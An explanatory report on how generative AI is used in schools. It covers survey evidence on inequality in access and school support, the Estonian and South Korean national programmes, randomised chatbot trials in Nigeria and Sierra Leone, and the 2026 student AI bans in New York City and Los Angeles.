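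Pew's survey is also a poor test of whether teenagers like Ana have any access at all. Ipsos, which ran the survey, gives internet access to panel members who lack it, and a device if they need one, so that they can take part. This removes the disadvantage that a survey of access needs to measure. Pew also covered only teenagers who live with their parents, which leaves out many young people in foster care.

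### Extra help or greater dependence

Heavy AI use in poorer homes could be beneficial, because it may give students some of the help that richer ones already had from private tutors or from parents who remember how to factorise an equation. A student whose parents work late may have only a chatbot to ask in the evening.

Alternatively, more of the poorer students may be letting a chatbot do the work. The Turkish maths experiment and the Chinese homework study both suggest that this can raise homework marks while lowering exam scores. In that case, poorer students would appear to be catching up until they took an exam.

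Pew's questions don't distinguish between these two readings. Teenagers said how much of their schoolwork they did "with the help of" chatbots, which could mean getting explanations or answers. They also rated how helpful chatbots had been "for completing your schoolwork". A student who copied every answer and a student who finally understood algebra could both truthfully choose "extremely helpful".

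The share who said "all or most" is still worrying, because a student who asks for an explanation only when stuck would rarely need a chatbot for most assignments. Some heavy use is innocent, such as when a student checks every finished answer or an English learner has each worksheet translated, but Pew's figures don't show how common this is.

Teenagers' confidence with chatbots is also an unreliable sign of skill. In Pew's survey, 37% of Black teenagers were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 26% of Hispanic and 23% of white teenagers. But students can misjudge how much they learn with AI, as those in the Turkish experiment did, so confident teenagers may be good only at getting answers from chatbots.

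Parents' attitudes may also play a part. Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* (2024) covers a 2024 survey in which parents of Black teenagers were more optimistic about AI's effects on learning and inequality, while parents of white teenagers worried more about cheating and biased content.

### Free tools, paid tools and home internet

In 2023, ChatGPT users had to pay to choose GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The company's first subscription cost $20 a month. In May 2024, OpenAI began giving free users limited access to a newer model, GPT-4o. Since then, the main advantage of paying has usually been higher usage limits. Paid plans typically allow more messages, uploaded files and time with the strongest models. Companies change these limits often, so schools should check them before assigning work that depends on a particular tool.

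A $20-a-month chatbot subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.8% of a $30,000 household income and 0.24% of a $100,000 one. It may add very little for ordinary homework, because a free chatbot can explain a quadratic equation well. It matters more in a long research project, where a subscriber can keep uploading sources while a student using a free version reaches the limit and has to wait or switch to a weaker model.

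Students who do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot are the most likely to reach those limits, and they are more common in the homes least able to pay. McClain and colleagues did not separate free from paid use, so the size of this problem is unknown.

A cheap phone can run a chatbot, but it is hard to write an essay on one. Switching between the chatbot, the sources and the draft on a small screen makes it tempting to paste in an answer without checking it. A sibling may need the family's only laptop, and a limited data plan can run out before the end of the month. Students without a reliable connection at home also cannot rely on a school AI account there.

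Valentine Torres, who teaches business at a high school in Indiana, avoids this problem by not assigning homework that requires AI. She told Vilcarino (2026), in *Students Are Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways. Is That a Problem?*, that her students lost access to a brainstorming tool when its maker introduced an age limit. General chatbots often have age limits too. A school can avoid these limits by providing tools made for students, but a teenager whose school provides nothing may have to choose between breaking a company's rules and going without.

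### What schools provide

Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, told Vilcarino that every student has access to AI, but asked, "do they have access to really high-quality AI literacy?" The fullest evidence on what schools provide is *AI Diffusion Gaps*, a survey of principals by the economists Campos and Singleton (2026). They emailed the principals of 73,239 public and private schools, got usable answers from 1,254 between December 2025 and February 2026, and weighted the answers to represent schools nationally.

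| What principals reported | Share of schools |
|---|---|
| Teachers were using generative AI by June 2025 | 90% |
| Staff had received some training on it by June 2025 | 64% |
| The school had no written policy on generative AI in place | 58% |
| The school had no licence for an AI tutoring product | 76% |
| The school encouraged students to use AI, with clear rules | 48% |
| The school discouraged students from using AI but did not ban it | 46% |

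Teachers took up AI faster than schools trained them or wrote rules for its use. Most principals (88%) said AI "never" or "very rarely" replaced ordinary teaching. Principals thought students mostly used it for homework and writing, where teachers are least able to see what happens.

To compare schools, Campos and Singleton combined seven measures into an index of "AI integration". Three cover support: a written policy, staff training and a licence for AI tutoring. The other four are whether the school encourages student use, how early its teachers adopted AI, how many administrative tasks the principal uses it for, and whether the principal expects extensive use in lessons within three years. Each measure has equal weight, and the score is in standard deviations.

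Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower. Among public schools, the gap between a school where 20% of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches and one where 80% do is about 0.22 standard deviations. In a group of 100 schools, a drop of that size would move an average school from the middle to about 59th place. The pattern also appeared when Campos and Singleton measured disadvantage by test scores or neighbourhood income.

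School type made a bigger difference. Charter schools, which receive public money but operate independently, scored 0.24 standard deviations lower than traditional public schools. The gap grew to 0.33 after the researchers accounted for neighbourhood income, racial make-up and state. Private schools scored 0.44 lower, or 0.39 after the same adjustment. In a ranking of 100 schools, either gap would move an average school from the middle to about 65th place or below.

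The private school result shows why a high score isn't necessarily an advantage. Many private schools serve well-off families, and some may have chosen to use little AI. Such a school would lose points for discouraging student use and for expecting little use in three years. If unsupervised AI use harms learning, that caution could benefit its students. But Campos and Singleton reported that the gaps remained in a narrower index that included only the policy, training and tutoring measures.

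They also examined why schools serving poorer students lag behind. Schools scored higher when the principal believed AI had improved learning, when enthusiastic teachers promoted it, or when there was money to spend on it. But these factors explained almost none of the gap between richer and poorer schools. District size explained about 36% of it, while spending per student added little. A large district can write one policy and negotiate one contract for 80 schools, whereas a district with two schools does nearly the same work for far fewer students. Giving each poor school a little more money for AI may therefore help less than letting small districts share training and contracts.

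The main weakness is that fewer than 2% of the principals responded. Principals interested in AI may have been more willing to answer a 15-minute survey about it, which would make schools look better prepared than they are. Campos and Singleton tested for this by offering randomly chosen principals guaranteed payments. The gaps were similar in the paid and unpaid groups, which is reassuring. But even the larger payments brought in only about six more principals per thousand, so the test provides little information about the other 98%.

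Some answers also depended on memory. Principals said that teachers at 6% of schools were using generative AI by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. A few teachers may have found earlier tools, but some principals probably misremembered the date. Principals can report more reliably on whether a school has a policy than on what students do with AI at home.

*Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, an earlier RAND survey by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, found a similar gap in guidance. Only 18% of public school principals said they had any school or district guidance on AI in 2023–24. The share was 25% in the schools with the fewest poor students and 13% in those with the most. Guidance has since become more common, but schools in poorer areas still tend to have less of it.

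### Training for teachers

Students depend on teachers who know how to use AI for learning, and richer districts started training their teachers sooner. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had provided some AI training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to a RAND survey reported by K-12 Dive. Across all districts, the share had risen from 23% to 48% in a year.

These figures show how many districts provided training, not how many teachers attended. Nearly all the district leaders said training was optional, so a district with 500 teachers could count as providing it if 40 of them came to one afternoon session. RAND also interviewed 14 leaders, who said they started with teachers' own tasks, such as planning lessons, before covering how students should use AI. A teacher could finish the training able to write a worksheet with a chatbot but not know how to teach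 students to ask it for hints.

Based on districts' plans, RAND expected nearly all low-poverty districts to have trained teachers on AI by autumn 2025, Education Week (2025) reported, but expected the gap with high-poverty districts to persist. Plans are weak evidence, because a district short of staff or money may not carry them out.

Newer surveys show that more teachers have had training, but they don't show whether poorer schools have caught up. The share of teachers with no training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Only 5% of teachers in the later survey said their training was ongoing. Rubin's *Survey* put the share with no training at four in ten in November 2026 and reported that 77% of parents wanted public schools to teach students to use AI effectively.

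In the most recent comparison by poverty, Campos and Singleton found that principals of more disadvantaged schools reported less staff training in every year up to June 2025. The $400 million that the Gates Foundation is spending on AI in schools could change this, but teachers warned that the money could widen the divide it is meant to close (Lake, 2026). That could happen if the schools best able to use new tools are those that already have trained staff and a clear policy.

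### Students with disabilities and English learners

AI can remove obstacles unrelated to what a lesson is meant to teach. A student with dyslexia can listen to a history source read aloud and dictate a response. A blind student can ask for a description of a diagram, and a deaf student can get live captions. An English learner can read an explanation of photosynthesis in Spanish beside the English version, then ask the AI what an unfamiliar word means without stopping the class.

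The same help can be right for one assignment and wrong for another. Having a text read aloud is useful in a history lesson, but it defeats the purpose of a reading test. A translation can let an English learner show what she knows about plants, but if a chatbot writes her whole lab report, she gets no practice writing in English. Teachers therefore have to decide what each assignment tests before they decide what help to allow.

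Chatbot mistakes can also do more harm to the students who need the help most. Plants respire all the time, but a chatbot asked for very simple English might write, "Plants make food in the day and breathe at night." A fluent reader could notice the error by checking the textbook, but a student who needs the simple version because she can't read the textbook is much less likely to.

Teachers of these students may turn to AI because they have too little other support. Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the use of online lesson-sharing sites such as Teachers Pay Teachers. Between 2015 and 2017, use of those sites grew especially fast in schools with more poor students, English learners or students with individual education plans, which set out the support a disabled student should receive. RAND researchers suggested that teachers there lacked the materials and guidance to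 adapt lessons for different needs. A chatbot can adapt a worksheet in seconds, but the teacher still has to check whether the new version is accurate and suits the student.

A student who relies on approved AI also needs that permission in writing, especially because some detectors have wrongly flagged English learners' own work as AI-generated. If the student's support plan included a line such as "may use AI to translate instructions but not to write answers", every teacher would know what the student may do. The line would also protect the student when one teacher encourages AI and another forbids it.

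McClain and colleagues do not report separate results for disabled students or English learners. Campos and Singleton asked whether schools' AI policies covered accessibility and special education, but a policy can cover both without students getting the right software or help using it. The national figures therefore provide little information about two groups that could gain a great deal from AI.

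### Whether achievement gaps are widening

Principals have opinions about how AI affects achievement gaps and learning, but not much evidence. Campos and Singleton report that 55% thought AI had no effect on achievement gaps within their schools. Principals were asked whether they agreed that AI was widening those gaps, and the middle choice was "neither agree nor disagree", so some of the 55% may not have known. A quarter of principals thought AI had already improved learning at their school, while 31% thought it probably or definitely had not.

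Pew's figures can't show whether chatbots widen or narrow the gap in exam scores between poorer and richer students either, because they measure chatbot use and not exam results. In Pew's survey, 20% of teenagers in the poorest households and 7% in the richest did most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, a difference of 13 percentage points. If doing so lowered a student's exam score by ten points out of 100, the average gap between the two groups would widen by 1.3 points. If the chatbot worked like a good tutor and raised scores by ten points instead, the gap would narrow by the same amount.

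Even that calculation assumes that AI affects rich and poor students equally. The same chatbot may help students who have well-trained teachers and harm students who don't.

Finding out would require following the same students for several years, with records of how they use AI and regular tests taken without it. Researchers would also have to separate AI's effect from other causes. A fall in poorer students' scores since 2022 could come from copying homework from AI, but also from absence, staff shortages or learning lost during the pandemic. Comparing scores in districts that introduced AI training at different times would give better evidence, as long as the early districts weren't already improving faster than the others.

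## Supplying AI to every student: Estonia, South Korea, Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The help that American students get with AI depends heavily on their school and family. A government can try to even this out by giving every student the same tool. Estonia began doing so in 2025 with a chatbot designed for learning. South Korea tried it with AI textbooks, which lost their official status within five months. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, researchers ran randomised trials of chatbot lessons led by teachers. These two trials provide most of the evidence on learning, and in both, students who started ahead gained more.

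Earlier technology had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite research showing that more computers and internet connections have not consistently raised achievement. Programs that adapt to each student's level or give quick feedback have done better, particularly in maths. Chatbots can also adapt to students and give quick feedback, but students can use them to avoid doing the work themselves.

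### Estonia's AI Leap

In the 1990s, Estonia's Tiger Leap programme put computers and internet access into every school. Its successor, AI Leap, began with upper secondary schools in autumn 2025. The first year included 154 schools, about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 (roughly ages 16 to 18) and about 4,900 teachers, according to a case study that Apolitical, an online network for public servants, wrote with help from AI. Schools can choose whether to join, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*, but nearly all have.

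Many students started using AI before their teachers did. In early 2024, 90% of upper secondary students in one Estonian study said they had used it for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers in the same study had never used it for work, the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht reported in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026).

AI Leap therefore began with teachers. From August 2025, they had free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and their schools set up groups where they could compare what worked in lessons. Two trained lead teachers in each school run these groups, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Ivo Visak, a former principal who heads the AI Leap Foundation, told GovInsider that teachers soon forget one-off, top-down training.

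Students got their own app in late January 2026. The government had planned to launch it in September 2025, but Estonia had no rules for protecting minors' data in such an app, according to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*. A change in the law in December 2025 solved this. In the meantime, about 900 students tested the app.

The AI Leap app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, which the company adapted with researchers at the University of Tartu. When a student requests an essay about the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT just writes it. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for testing the app, including whether it gets students to explain their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. Its answers are short and always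 in Estonian, except in language lessons.

This makes it similar to the hint version of the chatbot in the Turkish maths experiment, which made no clear difference to exam scores.

Estonian law treats a student's chats as private correspondence, so teachers can read them only with the student's consent. This protects the many students who write about personal problems. Even a teacher who suspects cheating needs that consent to see what the student asked the app to do.

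The first year's budget was €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. That is €200 per student, although the money also has to support teachers. A risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists 12 risks, including higher charges from a supplier, less honest schoolwork and more work for teachers.

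### How many Estonians use the tools

By March 2026, two months after the launch, 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated accounts. Just under half of those used the app each week, or fewer than one in five of the 20,000. In May, education minister Kristina Kallas said about half of the students were using the app, according to Fintech Baltics News, but that figure could include students who had opened it only once.

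Visak had expected this difficulty. Speaking to ERR News, he asked why anyone with a device in their pocket "that answers everything" would choose a model that asks "annoying questions instead". AI Leap has added a slower tool without replacing the one that worried its founders, because students can still open ordinary ChatGPT on their phones.

The choice could widen achievement gaps. A student who enjoys working things out may choose the app, while one who is behind on assignments may prefer a chatbot that writes them. The students who most need to practise thinking for themselves would then benefit least, even though everyone has the same account. AI Leap does not publish figures showing whether this is happening, and it lets teachers and students decide how much they use the app.

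The share of teachers who had activated their premium accounts rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, and the number using them each week rose from 1,456 to 3,523. (The March figures are slightly inconsistent, because 71% of 4,900 teachers is fewer than 3,523, so the percentage was probably calculated from a different total.) In a spring survey of nearly 800 teachers in the programme, 95% had used AI at work, though teachers who avoid AI may have been less likely to respond.

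National figures can hide large differences between schools. A participant in AI Leap's student programme visited five schools between February and April 2026 and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes the differences between the schools as the biggest surprise. At some, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to show how common this is, but making the software free clearly had not been enough for everyone there to use it.

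AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 upper secondary students at 18 schools in spring 2026. The point they made most often was that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* ("Young people want clear agreements on using AI", 2026).

Nobody yet knows whether the app improves learning. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. The trial uses standardised tests and students' chat records, and the university expects to publish results later in 2026. Estonia offered the app to the whole country at once, which ruled out a simple comparison between schools with and without it.

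Although those results aren't in yet, the programme expanded in autumn 2026 to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach children up to about 16. Basic school students don't get the app yet, and AI Leap is concentrating on training their teachers, as Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) explains. Some people think this is too cautious. Visak acknowledges that these students already use AI on a massive scale, so for now they are using general chatbots while their teachers are still learning about them.

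### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's government wanted AI to be part of the official textbook, and introduced AI digital textbooks in March 2025, starting with maths, English and computing. The software chose exercises based on a student's earlier answers and showed teachers each student's progress. Much of this was adaptive software, which selects from prepared material, rather than generative AI. South Korea's experience is therefore better evidence about how to introduce AI in schools than about how chatbots affect learning.

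South Korea's education ministry planned to train all teachers in digital technology by 2025 and allocated $760 million to this over three years, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It also published guidelines on protecting children's data. After hearing objections, it held back the planned textbooks for Korean and home economics and postponed those for science and social studies until 2027.

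Many teachers and parents were still unconvinced. They objected to errors in the software, extra work for teachers, more screen time and the amount of data companies would hold about children. Training could help with the workload, but it would not reassure parents who thought their children already spent too long on screens.

Members of South Korea's parliament disagreed over whether the AI textbooks should be official textbooks, which schools had to adopt, or "educational material", which was optional. On 26 December 2024, before any student had used them, the National Assembly voted to make them educational material, as Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Downgrades AI Textbooks to 'Educational Materials'... Education Act Amendment Passed* reported. The acting president vetoed the bill in January, but the ministry still let schools decide whether to use the textbooks in the first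 year, and only about a third signed up.

A new president took office in June 2025, and the National Assembly passed a similar law on 4 August. The law limited the definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books and excluded "learning support software using intelligent information technology", according to The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). Schools could still use the software as educational material, but it lost the legal and financial support that came with textbook status.

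Publishers had spent years developing the textbooks and complained that the government had changed the rules after they had invested. In July 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Industry Invested Hundreds of Billions* (the sums are in won) described companies with little hope of recovering their money. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reported that publishers also warned of layoffs and confusion in schools. Schools that had already applied to use the textbooks in the autumn had to reconsider their plans during the summer break.

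In *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters*, Yoo (2025) reports that supporters of the law saw it as a necessary pause for a hasty project, while critics thought it wasted large investments and hurt the country's ambitions in AI. The publishers were entitled to expect more stable rules, but their losses are not evidence that the textbooks helped students. A trial in a few hundred schools before the national launch could have shown whether they did, with much less risk to the publishers.

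The textbooks had official status for less than half a school year, which is too short to judge their effect on achievement gaps. Because only a third of schools took part, they were also no longer a way to give every student the same materials.

### After-school English in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial was much smaller and had a clear result. In mid-2024, about 800 first-year senior secondary students in Edo State attended after-school English classes for six weeks. They used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4, for grammar and writing tasks.

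Teachers led each session. They started with a suggested prompt, walked around offering guidance and further prompts, and ended with a short reflection exercise for students. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, compares the teachers to orchestra conductors.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports that the programme raised scores on the final test by 0.31 standard deviations. But that test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students in the programme had just spent six weeks practising. On the English questions alone, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from 50th to about 41st place in a group of 100.

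The comparison students had their normal schooling but no extra class. The gain therefore includes the effect of extra English practice with a teacher present, which might have helped without any AI. Isolating the chatbot's effect would have required another group with the same after-school hours, teachers and topics, but with textbooks instead of Copilot.

The combined effect of the chatbot and the class may still be the more useful figure for an education ministry deciding whether to pay for such a programme. The ministry needs to separate the two effects only if it could get the same result more cheaply without the chatbot.

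Students at all starting levels benefited, but girls and students with better earlier results gained the most. The after-school programme probably helped many students catch up with richer students elsewhere but widened the gap between stronger and weaker students in the same school.

### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

The Sierra Leone trial avoided the problem of extra teaching time by replacing ordinary lessons. The LearnLM Team and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how 12 government-supported schools used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that asks questions and gives hints. The trial covered 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classes across grades 7 and 8. Half of the classes in each grade at each school were randomly assigned to use it.

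Those classes were supposed to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The other classes had four standard lessons a week. All the teachers attended the same five to six hours of training before they knew which classes would use Gemini, so the training cannot explain the difference between the groups.

In a Gemini lesson on fractions, for example, the teacher first explained the aim and checked what students already knew. Students then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, one typing and the other taking notes and helping to think through the questions. They began with a prompt the teacher had written. Afterwards, the whole class discussed the work and the teacher summed it up.

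Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others over eight weeks, enough to move an average student from 50th to about 40th place in a group of 100. The plausible range is wide, from almost no gain (0.03) to a large one (0.49). *Teaching with Gemini* equates the result with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is so high because students in poorer countries typically progress slowly. The conversion implies that they gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a normal year.

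An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the trial's maths tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. However, Google employees led the write-up. Most of the analysis covers only the 1,423 students who took both the first and last tests, though the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of such trials, lists no link between dropping out and being in a Gemini class. The final test came straight after the programme, so it doesn't show how much students remembered months later.

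Unlike the other classes, the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, pair work and carefully structured lessons, any of which could have helped. The LearnLM team attributes the result to this whole approach, not to the technology alone.

Few students seem to have used Gemini to avoid thinking. Only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers, and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. Another Gemini model sorted the conversations into these categories, so the percentages are rough. The setting also discouraged copying, because students could not switch off Guided Learning, a partner was watching and the teacher was in the room.

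### Teachers, choice and evidence

How much choice teachers and students had helps explain how much they used the tools. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the full 12 hours, and some classes did more than double that. The LearnLM team had expected much less, because people often ignore new educational software when its use is voluntary. But in these classes Gemini was part of the maths lesson, so students didn't have to decide to open it.

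| Programme | Teacher preparation | Choice | Evidence on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's AI Leap | Premium accounts and school groups about five months before students got the app | Schools, teachers and students can each decide | Randomised trial under way |
| South Korea's AI textbooks | Plan to train all teachers, at a cost of $760 million over three years | Compulsory in the original plan, then optional | Too short-lived to judge |
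| Nigeria's English classes | Teachers led each session from a suggested prompt | Attendance after school | 0.23 SD gain in English, compared with no extra class |
| Sierra Leone's maths lessons | Five to six hours for all teachers in the trial | Teachers used the tool in lesson time | 0.258 SD gain, compared with ordinary maths lessons |

South Korea's ministry allocated a huge sum for training but still failed to win support for the programme. Teachers in Sierra Leone managed with one day of training, but a staff member at every school charged the tablets and dealt with technical problems. A country that copied the lessons without paying for this support might well get worse results.

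Compulsory lessons also need more evidence than an optional app, because students and teachers cannot stop using a bad product. Estonia could offer its app before knowing whether it worked because students who disliked it could ignore it. South Korea planned to make its textbooks compulsory without enough evidence that they would help.

### Why the same tool can widen a gap

The results from Sierra Leone show how a programme can help the average student and still increase inequality. Students gained an extra 0.195 standard deviations from Gemini lessons for each standard deviation by which their starting maths score was higher. At that rate, a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain 0.39 standard deviations more than a student who started one below.

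| Starting point | Approximate gain from Gemini lessons |
|---|---|
| One SD above average | 0.45 SD |
| Average | 0.26 SD |
| One SD below average | 0.06 SD |

The gap between the strongest and weakest of these three students would grow by about 0.39 standard deviations in one term. The weakest student would not get worse, but would have gained very little from two months of new lessons.

Reading is one likely reason, because a student who reads slowly has to get through Gemini's question before starting on the maths, and then has to write an answer it can interpret. Teachers in the trial reported gaps in both literacy and digital skills. The LearnLM team suspects that these gaps, along with motivation, held some students back, and more accurate models would not remove these obstacles.

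More time with the same lessons would be a slow remedy. If gains kept growing in proportion to time, which is unlikely, the student who started behind would need about seven times as many hours to match the gain of the one who started ahead. Teachers could instead give weaker readers shorter prompts, let them listen to the text, or spend more of the lesson sitting with them. These ideas are sensible, but the trial did not test them.

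A national programme can still narrow the gap between schools. Without AI Leap, an Estonian school with little money or interest in AI might have offered its students nothing, but its teachers now have the same premium accounts as teachers at other schools. However, the average gain across the country would not show whether the weaker students in those schools were catching up, so when the University of Tartu publishes its results, the figures for students who started behind will matter more to this question.

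## School bans in New York City and Los Angeles, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, stopped most of their students from using generative AI at school. Both had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release and reversed the decision within months. The new bans cover far more software, and organised groups of parents support them, but students can still get around them by using AI at home, as they did in 2023.

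### The first ban and its reversal

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so in January 2023, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). New York's education department worried that the chatbot would harm learning and that its content might be unsafe or inaccurate. It also argued that quick answers do not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills. New York's block applied only to the department's devices and networks, and schools could request access to teach about the technology.

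Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon adopted bans too. Seattle also blocked six AI writing websites, but Brookings' *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?* pointed out that students could open a chatbot on other networks, and that no district could keep up with the growing number of AI sites.

In May 2023, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the city to overlook what AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand AI in their future jobs. By August, Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In March 2024 it launched Ed, its own AI platform for students, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

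New York's first ban lasted about four months, so it provides no real evidence of how a ban affects learning.

### The draft that parents rejected

In March 2026, New York published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. It encouraged teachers to use AI for lessons and communication but discouraged them from using it for grading or discipline (Fordham, 2026, *NYC council members urge pause on AI rollout in schools*). Almost all student use was yellow, which left the decision to each teacher.

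Parents and privacy campaigners objected that the draft was unclear and did too little to protect student data. Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy called it "confusing, incoherent, and weak". The AI Moratorium Coalition, a group of teachers, students and parents, wanted to keep AI out of classrooms for two years. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said he had received dozens of complaints about children talking to AI programs to learn to read.

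In June, 29 of the council's 51 members signed a letter calling for an immediate pause. They wrote that the draft did not deal with AI's effects on learning, basic skills, critical thinking or mental health. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had taken office in January, blamed the previous administration for moving too fast. His schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". The city then delayed its final guidance and paused software purchases over the summer.

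### What New York's moratorium covers

On 2 September 2026, eight days before classes began, Mamdani and Samuels announced a one-year ban on students' own use of generative AI, from classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade (up to about age 14). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

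The city also said it would drop more than 38 programs that schools already used, or disable their AI features. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said schools could keep a product only if they could turn off its AI. She confirmed that the rule covered Amira, a reading tutor, and products from the textbook publisher HMH.

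New York City Public Schools requires high school students to take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and risks, and how to use it appropriately. Five pilots also let some students use AI, but each student can join only one. Any high school can apply, but the pilots together may include at most 50,000 students and no more than five classes per school. If the younger grades make up two-thirds of enrolment, 50,000 is about one in six high school students.

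| Pilot | What students do | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos their teacher has chosen | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use AI applications built for an assignment and examine the output for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
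| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to problems in their community | One class period a week for a semester |

The figures for Brisk Teaching are not quite consistent, because the same page describes one or two sessions a week of 10 to 15 minutes each, which is at most half an hour a week.

The policy exempts assistive technology in a disabled student's official support plan, such as eye-tracking software that lets a student write a paper without a keyboard. English learners can keep the tools they need, such as a translation app that the city developed for conversations with teachers. Students in career courses, such as computer science, may also use AI under a teacher's supervision.

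Teachers and other staff may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and handle routine work. They may not use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about whether a student moves up a grade or graduates.

The moratorium is temporary, and the city has promised to review it. A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, officials and experts must report in April 2027 on what should happen next.

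### Los Angeles blocks AI in every grade

Later that day, a committee of the Los Angeles school board held its first meeting on AI. District staff told the members that the district had already blocked all students from using generative AI on its devices until further notice. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches at the podium, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

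The decision covers about 378,000 students, including those in high school. Before the decision, students aged 13 or older could use approved AI tools after a lesson on "digital citizenship" and a review of the district's rules, K-12 Dive reported. On the district's Chromebooks, web-filtering software called Lightspeed now blocks any site or app it classes as an AI tool, and similar software does the same on tablets. Teachers can still use AI on district devices.

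Senior administrators decided on the block themselves. They said they were acting in the spirit of the board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time, though that vote set no limits on AI. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the AI committee, had thought the previous year's rules still applied. Another board member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the block but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board", Blume reported.

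New York's process was slower and more public, and the city rewrote its draft policy after months of complaints. The new version includes exceptions for particular groups of students and allows limited trials of AI in high schools. Los Angeles got a simpler rule by skipping most of these steps, and its board now has to write the policy. The committee is scheduled to meet until 7 April 2027 and must send its recommendations to the board by the end of the school year.

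### The case for a pause

Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with hard problems, getting them wrong and trying again. A first grader sounding out a word and an eighth grader solving for *x* both need that practice, and a chatbot can do the work for them. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to develop.

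The trials in Turkey and elsewhere support part of this argument, because students who had a chatbot solve their problems tended to learn less. But those students were mostly teenagers or adults, so the trials are weak evidence about a six-year-old learning to read. New York's ban also covers AI tutors that withhold the answer, which have not shown the same harm.

Mamdani's second argument was that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. This is close to right. The clearest gain among children of that age came from maths lessons in Sierra Leone, and Google employees led the write-up of that study. A trial with middle schoolers in Tennessee found at most a small gain. Research involving a company can still be correct, but the company's involvement is a good reason to want a second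 study before buying software for 600,000 children.

Safety is the third reason. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested the AI features in ordinary Google Search and gave them its worst rating. The features completed all 180 homework assignments in the test and missed signs of suicide risk, according to Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. The institute rated Google's Gemini chatbot for schools "high risk", partly because it treats a sixth grader and a high school senior the same. Google said the search tests used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries", according to PBS's *Google’s AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. That is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often students come to harm, but it is less convincing on homework, since many students do paste in their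 assignments.

On present evidence, younger children would lose little from a one-year pause, because no benefit to them is well established. The case for Los Angeles' block on high school students is weaker. In Nigeria, older students gained from English classes in which teachers guided their use of a chatbot, although the extra teaching may explain some of the gain. New York could test something similar in its pilots, but a complete block rules out such tests.

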